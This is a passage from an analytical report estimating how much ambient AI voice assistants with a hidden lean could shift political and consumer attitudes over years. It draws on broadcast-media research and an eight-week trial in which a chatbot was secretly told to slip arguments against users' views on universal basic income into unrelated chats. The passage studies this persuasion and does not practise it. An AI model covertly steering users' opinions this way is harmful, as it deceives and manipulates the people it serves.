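That curve describes hearing one claim repeatedly, and an assistant that keeps finding new facts might do better. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation's effect closely tracked the logarithm of the number of claims in it, which suggests that new claims have diminishing returns too. In the stealth experiment, the third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 in the lowest third, but their views moved no further. So few conversations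 per person are weak evidence about the effect of a hundredth remark, but the result doesn't support a steady increase with each conversation.

Advertising researchers use the term "wear-out" for the point at which an advert stops working. *Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis by Schmidt and Eisend, found that in experiments, attitudes towards the advertised product peaked at about ten exposures. At 0.7 remarks a week, a listener would reach ten in about 14 weeks. But according to New Neuromarketing's *Want to get your brand ‘on top of mind’?*, the same meta-analysis found that repetition improved attitudes more when people weren't very involved and when the exposures were spread out. A household that hears one olive oil recommended every week or two meets both conditions. Listeners may also take longer to tire of the recommendation if the assistant words it differently each time.

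In a related effect called mere exposure, people tend to grow fonder of a shape, face or tune simply because they have met it before, although with pictures the liking eventually levels off and falls. A voice assistant repeats only its voice and any brand names exactly. Mere exposure might therefore make someone fonder of Alexa or a brand of coffee, but there is no obvious reason it would make them like a tax policy that the assistant describes differently each time.

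Repetition can also annoy people and provoke reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be pushing. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment that found this reaction. Readers saw the same sentence about small loans reducing poverty up to seven times in one newspaper article. Repetition made the sentence more believable, but it also made the article look like an attempt to persuade, which made readers believe the sentence less.

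*How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* (Skurka and Keating, 2024) tested the effect of showing people adverts against distracted driving daily for nearly two weeks. The adverts made people think more about the message and resist it more, but did not change their attitudes. Anger grew steadily with repeated exposure, but weariness with the message did not. These adverts were openly persuasive, so an opinion slipped into a voice assistant's answer about mortgages might provoke less anger, at least until the listener notices a pattern.

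One sign that repetition might make effects last longer comes from *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), which reports that people repeatedly exposed to manipulative chatbot answers returned less fully to their earlier behaviour. This was an association, and the follow-up lasted only a week. But if more exposure does make effects last longer, the model's ceiling is too low.

### Effects that grow after the message

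The sleeper effect is the main exception to the rule that persuasion fades. It occurs when people discount a good argument because they distrust its source, then later remember the argument better than their reason for discounting it. The idea comes from the Second World War, when researchers showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and found that its effect on their opinions was larger after nine weeks than after five days.

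The sleeper effect, in which a message from a doubted source becomes more persuasive over time, depends on conditions that are rarely met when people use a voice assistant in the kitchen. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined the available experiments and found that both the argument and the reason for doubting it have to make a strong first impression. A half-heard remark doesn't do that. The later increase in persuasion was larger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for doubt after receiving it.

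The more plausible case is a long conversation followed by news that discredits the source. A driver might spend half an hour discussing immigration with an assistant, then read that its maker had slanted the answers. At first, the driver would probably discount the assistant's arguments, but they could regain some influence as the driver forgot the news story.

A sleeper effect may also occur with sources that people trust. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *‘Sleeper effect’ accounts for durability of weak messages from credible sources* describes research, co-written by Albarracín, in which weak arguments gained influence over time as long as the source remained credible. Many households see their smart speaker as closer to this kind of source. If the effect applied to passing remarks, same-day measurements would understate the later influence, and the model would need retention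 above 100% for a while. None of the AI follow-ups shows such an increase on average.

### Rival messages, trust and family talk

The model leaves out everything else the listener hears. This matters less than it may seem for messages that would have reached them anyway, such as television news or a relative's opinions. S(t) compares the listener with the same person living without the leaning remarks, and both hear these messages. The retention figures also come from people living their ordinary lives between surveys, so they already include some of the weakening caused by rival arguments. The omission matters more for messages that respond to the assistant. If its remarks on rent control prompt a newspaper to publish a rebuttal, or prompt the listener to look for one, the effect per remark falls.

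Growing trust could instead make each remark more persuasive. During the four weeks before the stealth experiment began, participants' average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The stealth arguments later moved people who had trusted the platform by 0.060 SD and those who had not by 0.021 SD, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance. If years of good recipes and correct directions tripled the effect of each remark, the ceiling in the worked example would also triple, to about 0.22 SD. That would require trust to keep growing, and a few confident but wrong answers, such as about train times, might stop it from doing so.

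Conversation at home could either spread drift or contain it. Suppose a mother hears all the assistant's slanted remarks, her husband hears none, and they talk until their views meet in the middle. Each ends up with half of her original shift, so the household's average stays the same. But if she repeats half the remarks to him, and he repeats the ones he likes back to her, both hear more of them. Hearing half as many remarks again from family members would raise the ceiling from 0.07 to 0.11 SD, assuming a repeated remark has the same effect as the original. A teenager who argues aloud with the assistant would reduce the drift for everyone in earshot.

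## What years of radio, television and news feeds did to attitudes

The worked example assumes that each leaning remark moves a listener by 0.02 SD and that a tenth of that shift never fades. It predicts a total shift of about 0.14 SD after one year and 0.43 SD after five. Nobody can check this against ambient assistants yet, but it can be compared with the effects of slanted radio and television, which have reached people for decades. If years of watching or listening to a partisan channel moved people less than the example predicts for a few remarks a month, the example's numbers are probably too high.

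Researchers can rarely assign people at random to decades of radio, television or news feeds, and their randomised trials last weeks or months. Randomised trials give the strongest evidence of cause, followed by natural experiments, and comparisons of heavy and light viewers give the weakest.

### Heavy and light television viewers

In the 1970s the American communication researcher George Gerbner proposed that patterns repeated across thousands of television programmes shape how people picture the world, a process he called cultivation. Cultivation researchers count what appears on screen and then ask viewers about real life. *Audience Research*, from the Museum of Broadcast Communications, describes prime-time schedules in which crime was at least ten times as common as in reality and men outnumbered women three to one. Gerbner expected heavy viewers to give answers closer to what television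 shows, for instance by overestimating danger.

Cultivation theory, which holds that long-term viewing draws people's views toward what television shows, is the older theory most like slow persuasion, and it has been widely studied. *Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) pooled 3,842 estimates from 406 samples and found an average correlation of 0.107, which barely changed over five decades. This means that people who watch one standard deviation more television than average hold views that are, on average, 0.107 standard deviations closer to television's version. If 100 people lined up by how closely their views matched that version, such a viewer would stand about four places from the middle.

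Even the link between heavy viewing and fear may not be an effect of television. People who watch a lot differ from people who watch little in age, income, health and where they live, and any of these could affect how dangerous the world seems. Doob and Macdonald found in 1979 that heavy viewing no longer predicted fear among people in Toronto once they allowed for crime in each person's neighbourhood. Hughes and Hirsch reanalysed the surveys that Gerbner's team had used, and the link disappeared when they controlled for demographic differences. Most later studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show which came first, the viewing or the belief. The correlations are also larger in small samples, which often happens when researchers publish striking results and leave others unpublished.

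The comparison could also miss a real effect. Nearly everyone in these surveys watched some television, so if it changed the attitudes of light and heavy viewers equally, the correlation would be zero. Similarly, if a kitchen speaker influenced everyone in a family equally, comparing those who talk to it with those who never do would show no effect.

### Towns that got Fox News early

In a natural experiment, an outside event exposes one group of people to something but not a similar group. The launch of Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, came close to being one. It started in October 1996, but each local cable company decided when to carry it, so neighbouring towns got it in different years.

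DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), compared 9,256 towns and found that between 1996 and 2000 the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox News than in towns without it. The two groups of towns had not differed in this way in earlier elections, before the channel existed. Republicans also gained 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox News hardly covered, so viewers' general outlook seems to have shifted, not only their opinion of George W. Bush.

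Only some people in each town watched, so the effect on viewers was larger than the effect on the town as a whole. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that the channel persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, counting anyone who had watched in the past week as a viewer. If only people who recorded at least one full half-hour in a week-long viewing diary are counted, the estimate is 11% to 28%. Part of the gain came from higher turnout, though, which doesn't necessarily show a change in attitudes because some conservatives may just have become more likely to vote.

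Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found a serious error in the data behind this result. Nearly 40% of the towns that supposedly lacked Fox News in 2000 actually had it. With better data, the estimated effect on the overall Republican vote rose from 0.15–0.2 points to 0.26–0.36.

They also used channel numbers as a second source of near-random variation. People watch a channel more when its number is low, and the number often depended on which slots a cable company had free when the channel arrived. Where Fox News had a lower number, people watched about 2.5 more minutes of it a week, and the Republican vote among the people this affected was 0.3 points higher. Satellite subscribers in the same area had a different channel list, and reassuringly, the cable number didn't predict how much they watched. The same method gave an imprecise estimate of zero effect for MSNBC, which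 moved left during those years.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of viewing and voting. They estimated that without Fox News, the Republican vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 lower in 2004 and 6.34 lower in 2008. They attribute the growing effect to a larger audience and a more conservative slant (a higher dose, in the terms of the worked example) rather than to drift building up over the years.

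DellaVigna and Kaplan found no decline in the effect between 2000 and 2004. That doesn't show that the influence was permanent, because people were still watching. Steady exposure would keep the shift at its maximum even if it would fade once they stopped.

### Talk radio and propaganda

Radio is closer to an ambient assistant because people hear it while doing something else. Amarasinghe and Raschky (2024) note that people often listen to talk shows alone, while driving or working. Until 1987, a federal rule called the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to air contrasting views on controversial issues. After its repeal, conservative talk shows spread quickly, led by Rush Limbaugh's, which went national in 1988.

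Xiong (2024), in *Political Talk Radio and Rural Conservatism*, treats drivers as a captive audience for political talk shows. Talk was mostly on AM radio and music on FM, so drivers with long commutes and few FM stations had little else to listen to. Surveys from 1994 and 1996 confirm that people in this position listened to more political talk. After 1988, Republican candidates gained ground in counties with long commutes and few FM stations. In counties with short commutes, the number of FM stations made no difference.

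Xiong's checks make the radio explanation fairly convincing. Longer commutes did not predict Republican gains in counties with more than five FM stations, or in the National Radio Quiet Zone, an area around the Virginia–West Virginia border where the government restricts transmitters to protect scientific and military equipment. The effect also wasn't detectable where fewer than 80% of households had a car. This is the nearest thing to evidence about years of listening in cars, but it consists of county election results, so it can't show whether individual drivers changed their views.

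Talk radio grew most after 1987 in markets where it had been rare in 1980. In *From the Dial to the Aisle*, Pienkny (2025) therefore compared counties by how much growth the 1980 figures predicted. The gap in the Republican vote between the top and bottom quarters of counties by predicted growth widened by 4.1 points in presidential elections, 3.9 in Senate elections and 5.8 in House elections. The gap appeared by 1992 and was still there more than 30 years later. As with Fox News, the broadcasts continued throughout, so the study doesn't show whether the gap would have lasted without them.

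Exposure shrank in one case, an earlier wave of right-wing radio in the 1950s and 1960s. Republican congressional candidates gained almost two points in counties where the shows were newly on the air, according to ICPSR's *Rediscovering how mid-century conservative talk radio influenced American politics*. An account published by the Cato Institute says the effect partly wore off later because the shows declined under government pressure and other counties caught up. Only the first reason involves fading influence, and the account doesn't separate the two.

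Fewer of these studies measure attitudes than votes, but research on Limbaugh's audience in 2016 and 2020 combined measures of exposure to his show with surveys of individuals. In counties with more exposure, Republicans expressed more conservative views and Democrats expressed more moderate ones.

Propaganda in dictatorships and wars had more dramatic results. Studies cited in Pienkny's review link Nazi radio to antisemitic acts, and the broadcasts of Father Coughlin, an American populist priest with up to 30 million weekly listeners, to lower support for Franklin Roosevelt in 1936. In Rwanda, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive a station calling for violence with villages where hills blocked the signal, and attributed about a tenth of the killing in the 1994 genocide to the station. But repeatedly hearing a message does not guarantee agreement. Serbian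 radio made Croats who picked it up across the border more hostile to Serbs.

These stations broadcast during persecution and war, often with state backing, so their effects are a poor guide to how much, if at all, a voice assistant would shift attitudes by occasionally favouring one side on rent control.

### Paying people to change their news

Broockman and Kalla ran the best-known randomised trial of partisan television. In late 2020 they recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers who hardly ever watched CNN, a rival channel to its left. According to CJR (2022), the participants reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans. The researchers offered about 300 of them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week instead, for a month. This group watched nearly six hours of CNN a week on average, or about 25 hours in all.

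According to News Literacy Matters' summary, *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022), their attitudes to current events and policies were less polarised after the month, and their views of politicians and parties were more moderate. The differences that drew most attention were about 5 to 13 percentage points on individual questions. Support for voting by mail, for example, was about 7 points higher in the CNN group. Differences that draw attention tend to be the largest of many, so the typical shift was presumably smaller.

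Broockman and Kalla attribute part of the change to what they call partisan coverage filtering. Picot, who interviewed them, describes this in *Priority Theme Spotlight* as networks choosing what to report according to whether it helps their side. A Fox viewer who switched to CNN heard about events that Fox had barely covered. The paper's final title, *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, reflects this emphasis on learning.

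The trial shows that committed partisans can change their minds after a month of different news. It provides little evidence about the effect of half-heard remarks, because participants had to take quizzes on what they watched, which gave them a reason to pay attention. They also watched both more CNN and less Fox, and either could have caused the change.

Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, ran a much longer trial in Türkiye. They exposed people to online news from the other political side for seven months and found that their views became more moderate. That is long for a media trial, but only about an eighth of the five years in the worked example.

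### Switching a feed's algorithm on or off

Social media companies use algorithms to choose which posts appear first in people's feeds. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

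Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found a different result in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They paid 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to spend seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 SD to the right on an index of policy and news questions (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. People who switched in the other direction barely moved (0.02 SD, which could easily be chance).

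The algorithm favoured conservative posts only slightly, with about 17% of the posts it showed being conservative, compared with 15% in the chronological feed. It had a larger effect on which sources appeared. Posts from news organisations fell from 27% of the feed to 11%, while posts from political activists rose.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because of whom people follow. Users who tried the algorithm began following conservative activists, and their chronological feeds would then have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Switching off the algorithm doesn't undo those choices. If this is right, the Meta researchers found no effect because they removed the algorithm from people it had already influenced.

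The X trial supports this explanation in one important way, since switching off the algorithm had no effect there either. But there are other possible reasons for the difference:

- People who used X's chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and may react differently to the same posts. They were also older and better educated on average.
- X's algorithm favoured conservative content in 2023. Facebook's and Instagram's may have had less of a lean for researchers to remove.
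- The result for switching on the algorithm comes from only about 1,200 people.
- Gauthier and colleagues asked about issues then in the news, such as the investigations into Donald Trump. They found no change in party loyalty or in hostility between parties, which is consistent with the Meta results.

The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that party identity may take much longer than a few weeks to change. If so, short trials of assistants could miss the change, but nobody has shown that party identity does change with time.

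A voice assistant could have a lasting influence in the same way as X's algorithm. Suppose a driver asks for something to listen to and the assistant suggests a political podcast. If she subscribes, she might hear 50 episodes a year. Replacing the assistant with a neutral one would not cancel her subscription. A count of the assistant's own politically slanted remarks would include the suggestion but not the episodes.

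### Audiences that could not leave

Very few researchers have measured the attitudes of people who had to listen. The clearest example is a trial in Ghana, described in *Moderation from Bias* (2015), in which commuter minibuses (*tro-tros*) were randomly assigned to play live talk radio from a pro-government, pro-opposition or neutral station, or no radio. Passengers who heard a station from their own side did not become more extreme, while those who heard one from the other side became more moderate, apparently because the rival arguments persuaded them.

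This study is about as close as the older literature gets to a passenger overhearing a slanted assistant. It suggests that captive listeners don't always resist. But the exposure lasted only a minibus ride, and the researchers chose Ghana partly because party loyalties might be looser in a young democracy, so committed American or British partisans might react differently.

From 1990, Channel One supplied American schools with free video equipment. In return, the schools showed most pupils a daily 12-minute news programme that included two minutes of adverts. In 1993 Greenberg and Brand compared Michigan pupils in schools with and without the programme. Pupils who saw the broadcasts rated the advertised products more highly and gave more materialistic answers, but did not report buying more of the products. The schools had chosen whether to sign up, so the pupils may already have differed.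 Even so, the study measured attitudes to brands after repeated exposure in a place children couldn't leave.

Other transit research measured behaviour. Habyarimana and Jack put messages inside more than 1,000 Kenyan minibuses urging passengers to speak up about dangerous driving, then compared insurance claims, which fell by at least half. The messages gave passengers a reason to act on a fear they already had, which is different from changing an opinion.

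No trial seems to have tracked the political or consumer attitudes of employees who heard background radio at work, so the Burger King headset has no close precedent.

### Why adverts and campaign visits seem to do so little

The results for Fox News and talk radio are surprising given research on election campaigns, which spend billions of dollars on persuasion but appear to achieve very little. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as doorstep visits, calls and mailings. Their best estimate of its effect on whom Americans vote for in a general election was zero. Contact months before the vote sometimes persuaded people, but the effect had faded by election day.

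Adverts do slightly better in the short term. In 2020 Coppock, Hill and Vavreck reported on 59 experiments in which 34,000 people watched presidential campaign adverts. An advert moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by less than a percentage point. The effects varied little with who made the advert, who watched it or when they watched it.

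The amount of exposure explains part of the contrast. A voter might see a 30-second advert a few dozen times, while a committed Fox viewer watched 14 hours a week. Opposing campaigns also respond to each other, so their effects partly cancel out. By the autumn of a presidential election, most people have already heard the main arguments, and they know that adverts are meant to persuade them. A news channel can change which events people know about, as the CNN trial showed, and can do so for years before a campaign begins.

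Different methods may also explain part of the contrast. Campaign experiments assign people at random, whereas the Fox News and talk radio estimates assume that channel numbers or old listening figures are otherwise unrelated to politics. The researchers tested this assumption in several ways, but they can't prove it. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no effect in an early draft of their paper. The 6.34-point estimate for 2008 calls for particular caution because it comes from a simulation.

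### Comparing the worked example with old media

Comparing shifts in votes with shifts on attitude scales requires a common unit, here the standard deviation (SD). If opinions follow a bell curve and the electorate is evenly split, moving everyone 0.1 SD in the same direction changes about 4% of votes. One percentage point of the vote therefore corresponds to about 0.025 SD.

| Exposure | Result | Rough size (SD) |
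|---|---|---|
| 2.5 more minutes of Fox News a week | 0.3 points of the vote | 0.008 |
| Fox News nationwide, 2008 election | 6.34 points of the vote | 0.16 |
| High rather than low growth in talk radio | 4.1 points of the presidential vote | 0.10 |
| X's algorithm for seven weeks | Index of political attitudes | 0.12 |
| Worked example after one year | Calculated | 0.14 |
| Worked example after five years | Calculated | 0.43 |
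| Worked example after five years, at 0.002 SD per remark | Calculated | 0.04 |

The five-year figure of 0.43 SD is nearly three times the largest estimate for Fox News, and the gap looks even larger given the difference in listening time. A 20-word remark takes about eight seconds to say, so 36 a year take about five minutes. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, the average person watched about an hour of Fox News a week, more than 600 times as much.

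If influence were proportional to time, five minutes a year would shift attitudes by about 0.0003 SD. Even the lower value of 0.002 SD per remark gives a shift of 0.014 SD after one year, almost 50 times as large.

Influence probably isn't proportional to time, and an estimate based on hours of television would probably understate the assistant's effect. The first few minutes on a subject may change opinions more than the thousandth hour. Most of an hour of cable news is unrelated to any particular issue, whereas every remark in the example is about the same one. A vote also depends on many issues and old loyalties, so it should be harder to shift than an opinion on rent control. Ten minutes of conversation with an AI moved people by up to 0.36 SD, so time spent watching television is not a reliable guide to the effect of time spent talking with an AI.

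These reasons could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it if the effect is 0.02 SD per remark. The lower value fits the history of broadcasting much better, though it may still be too high.

### What carries over to an assistant

Voice assistants differ most from radio and television in hours of exposure. People watched Fox News or listened to Limbaugh for hours each week, while an assistant that speaks only when asked gets a few minutes a day, nearly all of it about music and timers. Even the assistant with a daily news comment would produce only about half an hour of slanted remarks a year. The talk radio results would become directly relevant, however, if a car assistant chatted through a 40-minute commute.

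Partisan channels are also more consistent than an assistant is likely to be. A talk show host takes the same side on most subjects every day, so a listener who misses one argument hears a similar one tomorrow. An assistant could match this only if it leaned the same way on many issues. It also has less control over which topics come up, and that control accounted for much of the effect in the CNN trial. Someone who never asks about voting by mail won't hear what the assistant would say about it. But when someone does ask, the assistant can filter information much as a news channel does.

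But an assistant may reach more people who disagree with what it says than partisan media do. People who dislike Fox News don't watch it, and regular viewers mostly agree with it already. Broockman, quoted by PolitiFact, says partisan media have power partly because their audiences "don't want to watch alternatives". An assistant reaches people of every political view, even within one house, because they chose it for its recipes or it came with the car. The results from the Ghanaian passengers suggest that people who would never tune in to the other side can still find its arguments persuasive. The effect of a source also depends on what else is available. Talk radio had no detectable effect where drivers had plenty of music stations, and Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels. A driver with Gemini in the dashboard can turn on music just as easily, but may have no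 second assistant to ask.

The role of trust is harder to judge. By 2000 most Americans could have known that Fox News leaned to the right, and a sensible viewer would have discounted its claims. DellaVigna and Kaplan interpret Fox's lasting effect as a sign that many viewers didn't discount them enough. Users of an assistant with a hidden lean have no reason to discount what it says, which should make each remark more persuasive. If they discovered the lean, they might react as the Croats did to Serbian radio.

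The last difference is that one model answers millions of people. Rival broadcasters pull audiences in different directions, and a channel that becomes more extreme loses viewers. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that a more centrist Fox News would have gained 35 minutes of viewing per person per week in 2008, and that moving further right would have reduced its influence because liberal viewers would have left. They also simulated a single owner of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC whose only aim was to influence elections. That owner could have swung the 2008 vote by up to 29 points, compared with 19 for CNN and 16 for Fox News alone. These are theoretical maximums, but they show how much competition limits each channel's influence.

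An assistant's maker may face less of this restraint, since few people would stop using an assistant that sets their kitchen timers because of a remark about taxes. An update can also change the answers in every home at once. But if the assistant agrees with whoever is asking, the net national effect could be close to zero even if many individuals changed their views.

A shift too small for people to notice in themselves could still matter in an election. If each remark shifted attitudes by 0.002 SD, five years of remarks with the same lean would move the vote by about 1.6 points among the people who heard them. If a third of voters were in that group, the national result would move by about half a point. That is roughly the effect Martin and Yurukoglu estimate for Fox News in 2000, when Florida decided the presidency by 537 votes.

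## What trials lasting days or weeks found with AI assistants

Broadcasting history suggests that the larger numbers in the worked example are too high, but radios and televisions don't answer questions as AI assistants do. The best evidence on assistants comes from trials in which people used one repeatedly over five days to three months. The largest trial tested hidden persuasion in everyday use.

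### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform for their experiment on universal basic income (UBI). It had web search, a daily news digest and a hands-free voice mode, though people could also type. In summer 2026 the researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. They asked people who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their old assistant so the new one would feel familiar. For four weeks they paid everyone to use the platform for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims.

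The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups. Two groups, totaling 1,738 people, kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. The other 1,422 people got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, the chatbot was supposed to slip in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. A second AI model checked whether each remark sounded natural. If a remark in a closing paragraph sounded forced, the platform deleted the paragraph before the user saw it. During the final survey, one of the ordinary-chatbot groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Of the 632 people in that group, 514 took the survey.

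The researchers picked UBI because they thought attitudes to it would be easy to shift. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it relates to everyday worries about money and work. They also knew their two models could argue the case. In a test before the launch, one conversation about UBI moved strangers by 0.56 SD with the default model, DeepSeek V3.2, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5.

Eight weeks of stealth arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from a single overt conversation. The stealth effect was roughly as large as the effect of one campaign advert on opinions of a candidate.

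The chatbot never mentioned UBI to 40% of the stealth group, and it clearly argued its assigned side to only 44%, partly because it tended to hedge when arguing against UBI. Among the people it did reach, the estimated effect was 0.068 SD. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks without the news story and conversation starters they added in the last three weeks. An extra 11 weeks is a short time for a household that keeps its speaker for five years, so a slow campaign could eventually reach nearly everyone.

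The flat weekly surveys and the lack of a larger effect among people with more openings for UBI are weaker evidence against slow accumulation than they seem. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered UBI, so most of the surveys came too early to show much. The people with the most openings had only about one more persuasive conversation than those with the fewest. At the trial's average rate, that would make a difference of about 0.03 SD, which the researchers could easily have missed.

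Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first to see whether the effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the effect was so small.

The side test on social media gives some information about how quickly the effect fades. The chatbot's praise of social media had moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, and the effect was still between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for most of the following two months. Nine weeks after the praise stopped, it was 0.03 SD, or 16% of the original. We would expect 15% to be left if the whole effect fades by 60% a month, and 24% if a tenth of it never fades and the rest fades at that rate. The estimate is too imprecise to distinguish between these two cases, since the true share remaining could be anything from nothing to over half.

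One change in belief lasted longer than the others in that test. For at least eight weeks, people who had heard the praise remained about 0.1 SD less likely to think scientists agree that social media is harmful. Their overall view of whether social media does more good than harm shifted less at first and soon returned to normal. An assistant might therefore leave people with a lasting impression of what experts think even when their own opinion returns to what it was.

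### What people noticed

The stealth group rated the platform slightly more biased (by 0.12 SD) and slightly more intent on persuading them (by 0.13 SD) than the control group did. The differences were much larger for the overt conversation, which people rated 1.28 SD more biased and 1.55 SD more intent on persuading them than a chat about autumn.

Stealth users were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial limit on hidden persuasion, since a company that tries it may lose customers. That may be right, but so far the evidence covers only what users said they would do. During the eight weeks, the stealth group sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the platform just as much.

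An Alexa owner might be slower than a trial participant to give up the assistant, because the speaker also controls the lights and the rest of the family likes it. A Burger King worker can't switch to a different headset.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of the stealth arguments. The stealth arguments reached only about half the group, which accounts for a factor of two. Even among people who did get one, the effect was only about a fifth of the overt conversation's, so something else must have weakened the arguments.

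Length explains part of the difference in effect between the stealth and overt conversations, but less than a comparison of single conversations suggests. A typical stealth conversation had about 54 words about UBI, while the overt one had 212. But people who got any persuasive stealth conversation had 2.7 of them on average, so they read roughly 150 words about UBI in all. That is about 70% of the number in the overt conversation, but the effect was only about a fifth as large.

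Timing probably matters more. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect within minutes, while a stealth remark might be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who got an argument rose to 0.14 SD, or two fifths of the overt effect, though this comparison isn't randomised.

The rest may come from the conversation itself. Someone who spends ten minutes on one subject raises objections and gets answers, whereas someone asking for help with a household budget reads a sentence about UBI and goes back to the budget.

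The effect also depended on which side the chatbot argued. Stealth remarks moved opponents of UBI by 0.057 SD and supporters by 0.022 SD, while the overt conversation moved opponents by 0.22 SD and supporters by 0.42 SD. So the case against UBI was more persuasive than the case for it when the chatbot made it in full, but less persuasive when the chatbot slipped it into a chat about something else. An audit that counts slanted remarks wouldn't reveal this difference.

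### Whether laboratory persuasion carries into ordinary use

These results came during a debate over how much the laboratory findings matter, though nobody disputes that the laboratory effects are large. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, another write-up of the contest with elite debaters, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that AI reliably beat the experts across 18,978 conversations. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. In nine other trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

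Sceptics say that laboratory studies leave out the hard part of persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that it is harder to get someone's attention and then change a settled view. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional campaigning. The AI conversation itself costs almost nothing, so nearly all of the $48 to $75 is spent on getting people to take part.

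Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if superhuman persuasion were available to every campaign and intelligence agency, its effects ought to be visible by now, and he sees no evidence of them. His subtitle describes AIs that can out-debate people but "can't make you listen". Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion about persuasion outside the lab, but qualifies it with "probably" because it is hard to tell how persuasive current systems are.

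Linch's caution seems wiser. The stealth arguments shifted a hypothetical vote on universal basic income by about 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. If several companies' assistants were having the same effect on millions of people today, nobody would notice without a control group. The lack of visible persuasion is therefore good evidence against dramatic effects but almost no evidence about slow ones.

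The eight-week experiment supports the sceptics more directly, but scarcity explains only a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and a determined company could probably have a larger effect. The researchers deliberately used a restrained instruction. They added it to the system prompt and didn't train the models to be more persuasive, though other research has found that such training helps. They also tested only one issue, while a company could lean the same way on dozens, at a greater risk of being caught. The result doesn't rule out an effect twice as large, since its interval reaches 0.069 SD.

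Other features of the experiment, such as the payments and the suggested economic topics, probably made persuasion easier than it would be in real life. The researchers expect a smaller effect on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. But participants had been warned that they might see persuasive information, which may have put some of them on guard.

The experiment suggests that a discreet chatbot is unlikely to change many people's views much on one issue in two months. It doesn't show what happens after two years, because that depends on the small part of the effect that might not fade.

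The gap between experiments and everyday life is an old problem in persuasion research. Velez and colleagues cite a 1959 paper by the psychologist Carl Hovland that tried to explain why experiments and surveys gave such different results on attitude change. In most experiments since then, researchers have made sure that people receive the message, whereas outside the laboratory people may never receive it.

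### What a voice in the room would change

An ambient assistant is already in the kitchen or the dashboard, so nobody has to pay to reach the listener. This solves half of Simon's attention problem, but the listener may still not take in what the assistant says.

Several features of a voice product could make its remarks more effective than the stealth chatbot's:

- It can speak without waiting for a suitable question, and several people may hear each answer.
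- A listener can't skim past a spoken sentence as easily as a written one.
- People may keep it for years, long enough for rare remarks to reach almost everybody.

People may also resist an AI less than they would resist a person. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. All of them talked to a language model, but the researchers told some that it was another participant. People who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described AI as having fixed positions or no real opinions, so there seemed little point in trying to change its mind. However, few people have deep convictions about when to exercise, and the finding may not apply to a passenger who only overhears an answer and isn't part of the discussion.

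Other features tend to make voice assistants less persuasive. Spoken answers are short, and in the contest with the debaters, the AI lost most of its advantage when it had to keep to human speed and length. People also ask speakers about politics less often than they ask chatbots, and they may be doing something else, such as cooking, while they listen.

A rough calculation shows how these differences could offset each other. It adjusts the stealth result for the listener in the worked example, who hears 0.7 leaning remarks a week, using the lengths and attention levels assumed earlier for a passing remark.

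| Adjustment | Multiply by | Effect after eight weeks (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth chatbot, 1.2 arguments per person | | 0.034 |
| 5.6 leaning remarks instead of 1.2 arguments | 4.6 | 0.16 |
| 20 words each instead of 54 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Listener takes in 30% of remarks instead of 90% | 0.33 | 0.02 |

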